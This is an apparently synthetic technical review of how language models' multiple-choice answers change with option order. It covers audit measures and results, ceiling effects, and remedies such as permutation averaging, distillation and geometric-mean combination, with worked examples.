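# Averaging over option orders and distillation as remedies for position-dependent answers from language models

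## What it means for an answer to depend on position

Language models answer many multiple-choice questions. Researchers test them on multiple-choice benchmarks, developers use them to judge which of two texts is better, and software uses them to choose from lists of options, such as a customer's likely intent or the next tool to call. In most of these uses the order of the options carries no meaning, yet the answers often depend on it, so presenting the same options in a different order changes some of the choices. Researchers have developed two remedies. The first asks the question with the options in several orders and combines the answers. The second builds on the first by training another model to reproduce the combined answers, so that the question doesn't have to be repeated at every use.

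A school science question illustrates the problem. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) asked Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat (the correct answer), light, solar and electrical. They asked the question four times, and after each time they moved the last option to the top and the others down one place. The four resulting lists are the *cyclic orders*, or rotations, of the options. A list of K options has K cyclic orders, and each option appears in each position exactly once across them.

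| A | B | C | D | A model that follows the content | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | light | solar | electrical | A (heat) | A (heat) |
| electrical | heat | light | solar | B (heat) | A (electrical) |
| solar | electrical | heat | light | C (heat) | A (solar) |
| light | solar | electrical | heat | D (heat) | A (light) |

The two models are indistinguishable in the first row, which uses the benchmark's original option order. Phi-3-mini chose A in all four orders, but a different option was at A each time, so it gave four different answers, one of them correct. In the three orders it got wrong, it still assigned the correct option, heat, probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, compared with 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68 for the option at A.

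### How researchers read an answer

A language model generates text in small units called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The usual way to read a multiple-choice answer is to end the prompt with "Answer:" and look at the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) divides these four probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one, and takes the largest as the model's decision.

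That requires access to the probabilities. Many commercial services return only text, so researchers have to extract the letter from the reply. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, a study of Ukrainian exam questions for judges, used a program that looks first for an explicit "Answer: X", then for a letter at the start of the reply, then for the last letter standing alone. It mostly worked, but Llama 3.1 8B gave no readable letter on 47.5% of the calls in which it saw the full question. Ovcharov excluded those replies, so that model's accuracy is based on only about half of the items.

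Some ways of reading a model's answer don't use option letters. A researcher can compute the probability the model assigns to the text of each option and compare these probabilities after adjusting for length. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) examines *decision models*, which take in a context and a set of options and return a probability for each option in one pass, without generating text.

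However the letter is read, it must then be mapped back to the option text it stood for in that order before answers are compared across orders. Without this step, Phi-3-mini's four A's would look perfectly consistent.

Answers can also change because of noise. Ok and colleagues restrict their main analysis to deterministic readings of open models, assuming that the same prompt always yields the same answer. This assumption does not quite hold for hosted models. Ovcharov gave 8,128 items to Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice, in the same order and with random sampling turned off. The model saw only the options, not the question, and changed its letter on 132 items, or 1.6%. An audit that finds a few per cent of changed answers in a hosted model should subtract something for this noise.

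### Sensitivity to order and lean towards a position

*Order sensitivity* is a change in a model's answer to a single question, either in the option it chooses or in its probabilities, when the same options appear in another order. *Selection bias* is a systematic lean towards certain positions or letters, whatever option stands there, and detecting it normally takes many answers. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) drew 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, with exactly 250 correct answers at each letter. LLaMA-30B, an open model of that year, chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. This lean had a large effect on its score, which was 53.1% on MMLU as published, 68.2% with every correct answer moved to A, and 41.2% with every correct answer moved to D.

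Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. Accuracy on direct answers without examples still varied with the position of the correct option, by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 8.1 points for DeepSeek-V4.

When a model leans towards option A, it may be responding to the letter or to the first place in the list, since the two coincide in an ordinary list. *Letter bias* is the part of selection bias due to the symbol, and position bias proper is the part due to the place in the list. Moving the correct answer from slot to slot changes both its letter and its place, so this test cannot separate the two biases. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its own test.

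Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments to separate a preference for certain letters from a preference for certain positions in the list. They measured accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B and so on, then took the standard deviation of those accuracies. In the first experiment they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. If the model favored certain positions, this should even out accuracy across the letters. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation fell only from 5.5 to 5.1. In the second experiment they removed the letters and had the model write out the whole option, so that only position could bias its choice. The standard deviation fell to 1.0. They concluded that letter bias was the main cause of the uneven accuracy.

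The conclusion had exceptions from the start. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced lean without the letters. In two Llama 2 models, the lean grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that the two biases had been acting in opposite directions. Removing the letters also changes how the answer is read, so the second experiment changes two things at once.

Later studies disagree about whether letter bias or position bias dominates. In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) reversed either the letters alone, leaving the option texts in place, or the whole list, with each text keeping its letter. Three commercial models changed their answers more often when the whole list was reversed in 17 of 18 comparisons. Gemini Pro on MMLU changed 19.0% of its answers with the letters reversed and 32.1% with the list reversed. The Llama 2 models showed no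 steady pattern. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) replaced A to D with rare symbols that have no order of their own, and the bias persisted but shifted unpredictably as the symbols moved. Ovcharov relabelled options with Cyrillic letters and with digits. With the original labels and both replacements, Sonnet 4.6 picked the first slot on 9.0% to 9.8% of items, while its rate for the last slot ranged from 31.0% to 47.7%. He concluded that the bias was "positional first and token-dependent second", though he based this on very few models answering with the question hidden. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, still lists the question as contested.

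The mix of letter bias and place bias probably differs from model to model and task to task. The distinction matters little for averaging over orders, because rotating the texts under fixed letters moves each text through every letter and place together, so the average works against both biases. It matters much more for attempts to fix the problem by relabelling the options or dropping the letters.

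### The measures, on three invented questions

Studies measure these effects in several ways, and figures from different measures are not interchangeable. Suppose a model answers three questions, each under the four rotations of the options p, q, r and s, where p is always correct. Each cell gives the letter the model chose, the option text at that letter and, in brackets, the probability of each option text with a nonzero probability.

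| Order (A, B, C, D) | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r, s | A: p (p 0.9, q 0.1) | B: q (q 0.8, p 0.2) | A: p (p 0.6, q 0.2, s 0.2) |
| s, p, q, r | B: p (p 0.7, q 0.3) | C: q (q 0.8, p 0.2) | A: s (s 0.6, p 0.4) |
| r, s, p, q | C: p (p 0.7, q 0.3) | D: q (q 0.8, p 0.2) | C: p (p 0.6, q 0.2, s 0.2) |
| q, r, s, p | D: p (p 0.7, q 0.3) | A: q (q 0.8, p 0.2) | A: q (q 0.6, p 0.4) |

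**Flip rate.** Ok and colleagues count the share of questions on which the chosen text changes anywhere among the tested orders. Only the answer to question 3 changes, so the flip rate is 1/3. Liu and colleagues count pairs of orders instead. Four orders make six pairs, and the answers to question 3 differ in five of them (the first and third rows agree), so the rate over the three questions is 5/18, or 0.28. Wei and colleagues compare just two orders. Comparing only the first and third rows of this table would show no flips, so readers need to know which orders a study compared and how it counted flips to interpret its flip rate.

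**Positional skew**, also from Ok and colleagues, is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers, computed only over the questions that flip. On question 3 the model chose A three times and C once, so the shares are 0.75, 0, 0.25 and 0, and the skew is 0.31. A model that answered A under every rotation, as Phi-3-mini did on the radiator question, would reach 0.43, the maximum for four options. Questions 1 and 2 can safely be left out because the model chose the same text every time, and rotation puts that text at each letter exactly once. Over all twelve answers in the table, the standard deviation of the letter shares is 0.10, which is the flip rate times the skew.

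**Permutation sensitivity.** The first two measures see only which option wins. Liusie and colleagues compare the whole distributions:

$$\mathrm{PS}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\tau}\big[\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid x,\sigma),\;P(\cdot\mid x,\tau)\big)\big]$$

Here x is the question with its options, σ and τ are two orders, P is the model's distribution over the option texts, and D is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. In this example, D is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, and we average it over the six pairs of different rotations. On question 1, the first row differs from each of the other three by 0.2, and those three are identical, so the average is 0.1. On question 2, the average is 0. On question 3, four pairs differ by 0.4, one differs by 0.6 and one is identical, so the average is 0.37. The mean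 over the three questions is 0.16.

On Question 1, the model never changes its answer, yet it puts more probability on p when p comes first. A model is *order-invariant* in the strict sense if its distribution over the option texts is the same under every order, and in a weaker sense if its chosen answer stays the same. Here, the model is order-invariant only in the weaker sense. Liu and colleagues define both senses and use the weaker one because they consider it more practical.

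**Worst-order accuracy** is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every order tested. Only question 1 qualifies, so worst-order accuracy is 1/3, while the average accuracy over all twelve answers is 50%. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues proposed the measure in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) because an average of 0.5 can mean either that the model is right on half the questions under every order or that it is right half the time on each question. In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026), accuracy on multiple-choice questions about videos averaged 56.0% over the tested orders, but only 34.0% of questions were answered correctly under all rotations.

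This strict measure lowers a model's score for ignorance as well as for position bias. A model that guessed at random among four options each time, with no preference for any position, would average 25% accuracy but get all four rotations right on only 0.4% of questions. Testing more orders also cannot raise the score, so Liu and colleagues, who test K of the possible orders, describe their worst-case accuracies as upper bounds.

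Stability also does not imply correctness. On question 2, the model gives the same wrong answer four times. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) therefore reports both the share of questions whose answer is the same under every order and the share whose answer is correct under every order. In the table, these shares are 2/3 and 1/3.

Checking whether a model uses its letters evenly can miss position dependence entirely. Suppose a model answered the radiator question with A, D, C and B in the four rotations. Each letter comes up once, so there is no lean, but the texts behind the letters are heat, solar, heat, solar. Leans can also cancel across questions, if the model always picks A on some questions and each of the other letters on equally many. According to Liusie and colleagues, having no overall lean is necessary for a model to be insensitive to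 order, but not sufficient.

### Averaging, and training a student on the average

*Permutation averaging* asks the same question under several orders, maps the answers back to the option texts and combines them, most simply by taking the mean probability of each text. Averaging over every possible order removes the effect of the starting order, but K options have K! orders, which is 24 for four options and 3,628,800 for ten. The common shortcut is to use only the K rotations. These are enough on the radiator question. Heat led in the first order, and its probabilities in the other three add up to 1.20, while no rival's add up to more than 0.68, so heat has the highest mean. A majority vote over Phi-3-mini's four answers would have ended in a four-way tie, so the result can depend heavily on how the answers are combined. Averaging also has limits. On question 2 of the invented table it returns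 q, as before. Using the rotations also takes K passes through the model for each question, which makes alternatives attractive. One is prior correction, which estimates a model's lean once and divides it out of answers given in a single order.

The other remedy, *distillation*, does the extra computation during training. It trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, instead of on answers that people have marked as correct. A teacher whose outputs are averaged over option orders is a *debiased teacher*, and the student is trained to produce in one pass what took the teacher many passes. Liusie and colleagues proposed this for models that are sensitive to option order, using students far smaller than their teachers.

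A teacher can give its answer as a *hard label*, which is only the chosen option, or as a *soft label*, which is the whole distribution. Averaged over the four rotations, the invented model's answer to question 3 is p with probability 0.5 and q and s with 0.25 each. The hard label is "p". The soft label also shows that the teacher gave p only half the probability and gave r none.

Training then needs a number for how far the student's distribution S lies from the teacher's distribution T, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

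$$\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,S)=\sum_{a} T(a)\,\ln\frac{T(a)}{S(a)}$$

The sum runs over the options a, and any option with zero probability under the teacher adds nothing. Suppose that under one order the student gives p 0.4, q 0.1, r 0.1 and s 0.4. The divergence from the soft label is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.4), or about 0.22. It reaches zero only when the two distributions match. With the hard label, the formula reduces to −ln S(p), here 0.92, which keeps falling until the student gives p a probability of 1, even though the teacher gave it only 0.5.

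Liusie and colleagues average this loss over questions and over the orders in which the student sees the options. The target for a question is the same in every order, so any dependence on order in the student's output increases the loss. This encourages order-invariance but doesn't guarantee it, since the student may still read its options as a list and match the target only roughly.

The method also works with a teacher that returns only text. One draws an order at random, asks the teacher once and uses its answer as a hard label. Over many draws, the frequencies of these answers approach the averaged distribution, and the mean of −ln S(a) over them differs from the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(T‖S) only by a term that does not depend on the student. Liusie and colleagues point out that the reverse divergence, KL(S‖T), cannot be decomposed this way and so would not suit such a teacher.

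None of this training requires knowing the correct answers. The data is therefore easy to produce, but the targets include any mistakes the teacher makes consistently across orders. On question 2, the student would learn to give q a probability of 0.8 under every order.

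## How much order sensitivity audits find in recent models

The strongest audited models still change some answers when the option order changes, though far fewer than small models do. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) report tests run in May 2026 on 18 models that take both text and images. To measure sensitivity to option order, they used MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MathVision (mathematics problems with pictures). They asked each question under six orders and counted flips per question.

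ChatGPT 5.5 flipped on 9% of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 11% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 13%. Smaller models from the same three companies flipped on 17% to 23%. The open models ranged from 27% to 79%, and the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, flipped most often. Flip rates also varied widely by question type. In the baseline runs for a later experiment, which used at most 100 questions per benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 6% of CommonsenseQA questions, 10% of MMLU-Pro questions and 29% of MathVision questions.

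In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) tested four smaller models on 1,140 MMLU questions and on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They used only the rotations. The table gives their results when the models had to reply with only a letter.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
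| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

Every model flipped less on the benchmark where it scored higher, and more accurate models mostly flipped less. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites the same pattern across 41 model checkpoints and 12 benchmarks. The flip rate there followed both accuracy and the uncertainty of the model's output, though some of this relationship is arithmetic.

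### The ceiling effect

If a model's answer to a question flips when the options are reordered, at least one of its answers must be wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions under four rotations of the options and is right 98% of the time. It gives 4,000 answers, of which 80 are wrong, so at most 80 questions, or 8%, can flip. The maximum is lower if some questions account for several of the wrong answers. A model that is right 75% of the time gives 1,000 wrong answers, enough for every question to flip.

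Position bias is also harder to detect in a model that is unsure of fewer questions. Suppose two models always answer correctly when they know the answer and have the same bias when they are unsure, choosing the correct option 60% of the time if it is at A and 40% of the time if it is anywhere else. The weaker model is unsure of half the questions, so its accuracy is 80% with the correct option at A and 70% otherwise. The stronger model is unsure of only 4%, so its accuracies are 98.4% and 97.6%. With 250 separate questions at each position, the weaker model gets 200 right at A and 175 at B, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. The stronger model gets 246 and 244, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

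Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, examined the range of accuracy in which position bias is detectable. The study tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on five MMLU subjects, using every order of the options, which took 24,000 calls. Tamba publicly registered predictions before seeing half of the data. A chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if position made no difference, detected bias only where a model's basic accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Every frontier model scores above that range on standard MMLU, so Tamba argues that a null result there means "not measurable, not unbiased".

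The limits of this range depend on the test. A larger sample can reveal a weaker preference for one position, and flip rates remain informative above 95% accuracy, where GPT-4.1 mini still had a flip rate of 6.1% on ARC. The lower limit seems less general. Tamba attributes it to a processing burden that hides differences between subjects, but in Hanna and Feng's study the model with 59% accuracy on MMLU had both the highest flip rate and the most uneven accuracy across positions.

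Asking questions that have no right answer is one way to avoid the ceiling. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) describes a test in which models read that a future update would improve one of two attributes and had to choose which. Swapping the order of the two attributes changed the choice in 46.2% of pairs for Claude Sonnet 5 and 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Terra. On a scale from 0 (position makes no difference) to 1 (the model always picks the same position), Sonnet 5 scored 0.45 and Terra 0.07. A model with no preference between two attributes still has to pick one, so these changes aren't errors. They do show that a recent model's choice can depend heavily on order when knowledge doesn't settle the answer.

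Results for other recent systems vary with the type of model. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), decision models changed between about 1% and 33% of their answers when the options were swapped. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports position bias in every decision model tested, but in none of the 2026 language models used as judges.

No audit of this kind appears to exist for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1, among the strongest models of autumn 2026. The closest is *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), which is designed to test GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on eight option orders per question. It includes MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but runs these models at low reasoning effort. An audit of the strongest models would need questions hard enough to leave them unsure, because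 near-perfect scores on easier questions would hide most of any bias.

### Whether reasoning removes the bias

The October 2026 study by Li and colleagues, already cited for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, tested eight models in five languages. It measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy as the correct answer moves from A to D. The English test used all of MMLU, and the tests in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish used 1,425 questions each. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for models answering without worked examples. The last column gives the largest gap among the four other languages when the model reasons step by step.

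| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Worst other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 (Chinese) |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 27.5 (Japanese) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 12.4 (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
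| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The direct answers support this only loosely, since Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B. Reasoning had a clearer effect. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt narrowed the gap in six of the eight models, left GPT-5.2's unchanged and widened DeepSeek-V3.2's slightly. English results also carried over poorly to other languages. GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese was 20.8 points, which is far too large for the smaller sample to explain, although noise could account for much of a gap of two or three points.

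The prompt can add bias. Including five worked examples without reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points and Qwen3-1.7B's from 15.3 to 56.9. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed.

They then compared ordinary answering with *thinking* mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. With thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across positions. DeepSeek-V4 was already nearly even with the step-by-step prompt, so thinking could improve little, and it lowered the model's accuracy. The paper describes thinking models as "nearly immune to position bias". This is a broad claim to base on two models from one developer.

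A model's accuracy can be similar across positions even when its answers are unstable. When Hanna and Feng told Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering MMLU questions, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points. In a test like that of Li and colleagues, the instruction would appear to solve the problem, but the model's flip rate barely changed, from 54.7% to 53.3%. The same instruction did help GPT-4.1 mini, whose flip rate fell from about 20% to 13%.

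The commercial models that Paruchuri and colleagues audited all used some form of reasoning, yet they changed their answers on 9% to 23% of questions when the options were reordered. Giving two Gemini models a larger thinking budget on MMLU-Pro raised their accuracy, but their flip rates stayed between 8% and 12%. So there is fairly good evidence that reasoning reduces a model's overall preference for certain option positions, but it is less clear whether reasoning stops individual answers from changing with the order, since the evidence on that is mixed.

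### Law-school questions, and the trouble with one reshuffle

Questions on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) have five options. *Lost in the Logic* (2024), an early test of GPT-3.5 on LSAT logic puzzles, put the correct answer at each of the five letters in turn and found that accuracy depended strongly on its position. In some settings, accuracy was 30% with the answer at E but only 17% with it at A.

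In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) found no significant position bias in eight reasoning models. Each model answered 1,037 questions from ten past tests, first with the options in their original order and then with them shuffled the same way for every model. GPT-5 scored 98.8% in the original order and 98.7% after shuffling, while Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9% and 98.0%. No model's accuracy changed significantly, and none used the five answer letters significantly unevenly.

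GPT-5 gave only 25 wrong answers across both runs, so at most 25 questions could have changed between right and wrong, and five did. Two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 made many more errors, so many more of their answers could change. The 8-billion-parameter model scored about 63%, and 25% of its answers changed between right and wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model scored about 57%, and 30% of its answers changed, with 150 becoming wrong and 158 becoming right. Ku takes this balance as a sign that the changes were random and not driven by position.

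Reshuffling the options once can't show whether a model is sensitive to their order. Suppose two models answer five-option questions in two random orders. Model X is unaffected by option order but answers with some randomness, and has an 80% chance of being right on every question. Model Y always gives the same answer to the same list, but it misses the correct option whenever that option is in one particular position, which varies by question. Both models average 80%, and neither needs to favor any letter. Each is right in one order and wrong in the other on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of questions, with as many answers becoming right as becoming wrong, even though only Y's errors are caused by the order.

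Asking again in the same order would distinguish X from Y, because X would still change its answers on 32% of questions and Y on none. Ku's data allow a partial check of this kind, because in a different experiment each model answered every question five times without shuffling. Even without shuffling, the 7-billion model gave the same letter all five times on only 35.3% of questions, while GPT-5 did so on 92.8%. The first of GPT-5's five answers was right 97.3% of the time, compared with 98.8% in the main run, which is a bigger difference than the shuffle made. Noise on this scale could explain all the changes that Ku found, but it could also hide some real order sensitivity in the small models. Ku's count also leaves out changes from one wrong option to another.

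To control for random variation in two Gemini models, Paruchuri and colleagues asked each question six times in its original order and subtracted the flip rate from those runs from the rate across six different orders. On MMLU-Pro, about 51% to 75% of the flip rate across different orders remained, so roughly a quarter to a half of the apparent order sensitivity was noise. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no such control, so their flip rates of 9% and 13% include an unknown amount of noise.

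### Causes, and the value of a fix

An audit can show that an answer changed, but not why. Tamba found two patterns across the positions, a steady decline from A to D in weaker models and a drop only at D in models within a narrow band of capability, and named them "processing load" and "content ambiguity". These names are interpretations, since other mechanisms could produce the same curves. Paruchuri and colleagues used a Gemini model to classify the reasons for 126 sampled flips. It attributed 58% to the tested model rationalizing from the content of an option or a piece of evidence. Three such judges reached only fair agreement on a simplified version of the categories, and the researchers treat the labels as descriptions, not causes.

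*ABCD* (2026) reports that many models did best on MMLU-Pro with the options in their original order and lost accuracy after even small changes to the answer's position. The paper attributes this to reliance on position, but models that had memorized the published questions might behave the same way, and reordering alone can't separate the two explanations.

Audits also can't show whether a model would answer more accurately without position bias. Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini write an answer to each MMLU question before seeing the options and then match it to one of them. Its flip rate fell from 20.3% to 12.6%, but its accuracy stayed at about 82%. Ovcharov hid the legal questions from three models and moved the correct option through all four slots. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference for any slot, yet it was the best of the three at identifying the correct option from the options' wording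 alone. Reordering the options doesn't remove these wording cues, so a score can be free of position bias and still overstate what the model knows.

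## What averaging over orders guarantees in theory

Averaging over every order of the options makes any model's answer independent of the order they were given in. Whether the average also matches the answer an unbiased model would give depends on the kind of bias and on how the answers are combined.

An example with two options, p and q, shows the difference. Suppose that on content alone a model would give p a probability of 0.6 and q a probability of 0.4. These are the content weights. The model then multiplies the weight of whichever option comes first by 3 and rescales both weights to add up to one. With p first, the weights are 1.8 and 0.4, so p gets 1.8/2.2, or 0.818. With q first, they are 0.6 and 1.2, so p gets 0.333. The model's top choice is therefore always the option listed first. The mean for p over the two orders is 0.576, and it stays the same if a user types the options the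 other way round, because it includes both orders.

### The proof for all K! orders

As before, P(a | x, σ) is the probability that the model gives option a of question x under the order σ. The full average is

$$\bar P(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\sigma}P(a\mid x,\sigma)$$

Suppose a user supplies K options in some order and a program rearranges them in all K! ways. Each possible order comes up exactly once. Starting from another order changes only the sequence in which the program produces the orders, so the sum over them has the same terms and the same value.

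This argument is not specific to language models. Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018), in *Janossy Pooling*, use the same average to build neural networks that ignore the order of their inputs. They point out that this method can still represent any function that ignores order, because averaging such a function over orders leaves it unchanged. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, average over a whole group of transformations, such as reorderings of the inputs or rotations of an image.

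The proof also works for a product of the probabilities or a majority vote, since these too depend only on the collection of answers. It requires that the same prompt always return the same probabilities, so noise in a hosted model can still change a close result. It also requires a tie-breaking rule that ignores position, such as alphabetical order.

The guarantee comes from the averaging itself, so it holds even for questions unlike anything in the model's training data. Training on transformed examples gives no such guarantee. Lyle and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. Its predictions became more consistent across rotations of digits but less consistent across rotations of clothing pictures, which it had not trained on.

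### Rotations, random orders and sorted lists

As the number of options grows, averaging over all orders soon takes too many passes through the model. The table gives the number of passes needed for all orders and for the rotations alone, and the number of groups into which rotation divides the orders.

| Options (K) | Passes for all orders (K!) | Passes for rotations (K) | Groups of orders ((K−1)!) |
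|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 | 362,880 |

Rotating a list of K options doesn't change which option follows which, if we count the first as following the last. The possible orders therefore fall into groups of K, and rotation only turns an order into others in its group. The average over rotations is the same for every starting order within a group, but it can differ between groups.

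This can happen even when the model's only bias is a fixed preference for certain slots. Suppose the content weights are 0.50 for p, 0.05 for q and 0.45 for r, and the model multiplies the weights in the three slots by 9, 3 and 1.

| Orders in the average | Mean for p | Mean for q | Mean for r | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p q r, r p q, q r p | 0.456 | 0.078 | 0.466 | r |
| r q p, p r q, q p r | 0.498 | 0.076 | 0.426 | p |
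| All six | 0.477 | 0.077 | 0.446 | p |

In both groups, each option appears in each slot once. But when the weak option q is in the top slot, the option in the second slot wins easily. That option is r in the first group and p in the second, so reversing the list, which moves it from one group to the other, changes the averaged answer.

With two options, the rotations include every possible order, so the guarantee covers every order. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, confirmed this on a yes-or-no task, using a tool that turns ordinary language models into decision models. Reversing the options changed 18.0% of the answers based on a single order and none of the averaged answers.

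Another approach is to average over m randomly drawn orders. Murphy and colleagues show that a single random order gives an unbiased estimate of the full average and that more orders reduce the variance. In the two-option example, one draw gives p either 0.818 or 0.333, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The mean of m independent draws has a standard deviation of 0.24/√m. With eight draws, the mean still has a 14% chance of falling below 0.5, in which case q wins. Liu and colleagues call the method order-invariant only in expectation, meaning that a user gains nothing by listing a favored option first, but two runs on the same question can disagree.

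One advantage of random orders over rotations is that they change which options appear next to each other. On MMLU-Pro, Liu and colleagues found that worst-order accuracy was 8.7 points below average accuracy after averaging over rotations and 7.8 points below after averaging over eight random orders, even though most of these questions have more than eight options. They suggest that rotation preserves some bias because it keeps the relative order fixed.

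Sorting the options first gives exact invariance to their original order with any number of passes, even one. Zhang and colleagues propose sorting the options by their text and then rotating the sorted list, so that the prompts depend only on which options there are. They derive the invariance but do not test it. However, invariance does not by itself remove the slot preference. If a program sorts p and q alphabetically and asks once, p always comes first and always gets 0.818. The preference is still at full strength and now favors options early in the alphabet, so renaming p to sort after q would change the answer. Murphy and colleagues likewise warn that a fixed ordering is useful only if it suits the task.

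They also describe a compromise in which the function sees only k items at a time. With k = 2, this means asking the model about every ordered pair of options, which takes 90 passes for ten options instead of 3,628,800. The result is exactly invariant to option order, but the model never compares more than two options at once.

### Arithmetic mean, geometric mean and vote

In the two-option example, the arithmetic mean gave p 0.576 instead of the 0.6 justified by its content. The normalized geometric mean does better. It multiplies an option's probabilities across the orders, takes the nth root for n orders (here the square root), and rescales the results to add up to one.

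| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| p listed first | 0.818 | 0.182 |
| q listed first | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.576 | 0.424 |
| Geometric mean before rescaling | 0.522 | 0.348 |
| Geometric mean after rescaling | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Majority vote | 1 vote | 1 vote |

To see why it recovers the content weights exactly, write the model's bias as a formula:

$$P(a\mid x,\sigma)=\frac{c(a)\,b(\sigma(a))}{Z_\sigma}$$

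Here c(a) is the content weight of option a, σ(a) is the slot it occupies, b is the multiplier for that slot, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over the K rotations, option a visits every slot once, so the average is

$$\frac1K\sum_{\sigma}\ln P(a\mid x,\sigma)=\ln c(a)+\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ln b(j)-\frac1K\sum_{\sigma}\ln Z_\sigma$$

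The last two terms are the same for every option, so rescaling removes them and leaves c(a). Zhang and colleagues give this proof and note that the arithmetic mean lacks this property. It averages fractions whose denominators depend on which option is in the favored slot (2.2 with p first and 1.8 with q first). In the three-option example, the geometric mean gives 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45 from either starting list, so under this kind of bias, averaging over K rotations gives the same result as averaging over all K! orders.

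The arithmetic mean is exact if the position preference adds to probabilities instead of multiplying them. Suppose an option's unbiased probability is 0.6, and the first slot adds 0.2 while the second subtracts 0.2. The option then gets 0.8 and 0.4, whose arithmetic mean is 0.6, while the renormalized geometric mean is 0.620. But an additive preference can't hold near certainty, because 0.95 plus 0.2 is more than 1. A multiplicative preference is the more natural assumption for a language model, which computes its probabilities by exponentiating scores, so a fixed bonus to a slot's score multiplies that slot's weight.

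The slot multipliers can differ from one question to the next without affecting the geometric mean, because each question is averaged separately. Prior correction reuses one estimate of the slot preference across questions, so it works only on questions where that preference is similar. Zheng and colleagues obtain their estimate from the same algebra, but average the logarithms for each letter instead of each option. In the two-option example, this gives the first slot 0.75 and the second 0.25, which is the correct ratio of 3 to 1.

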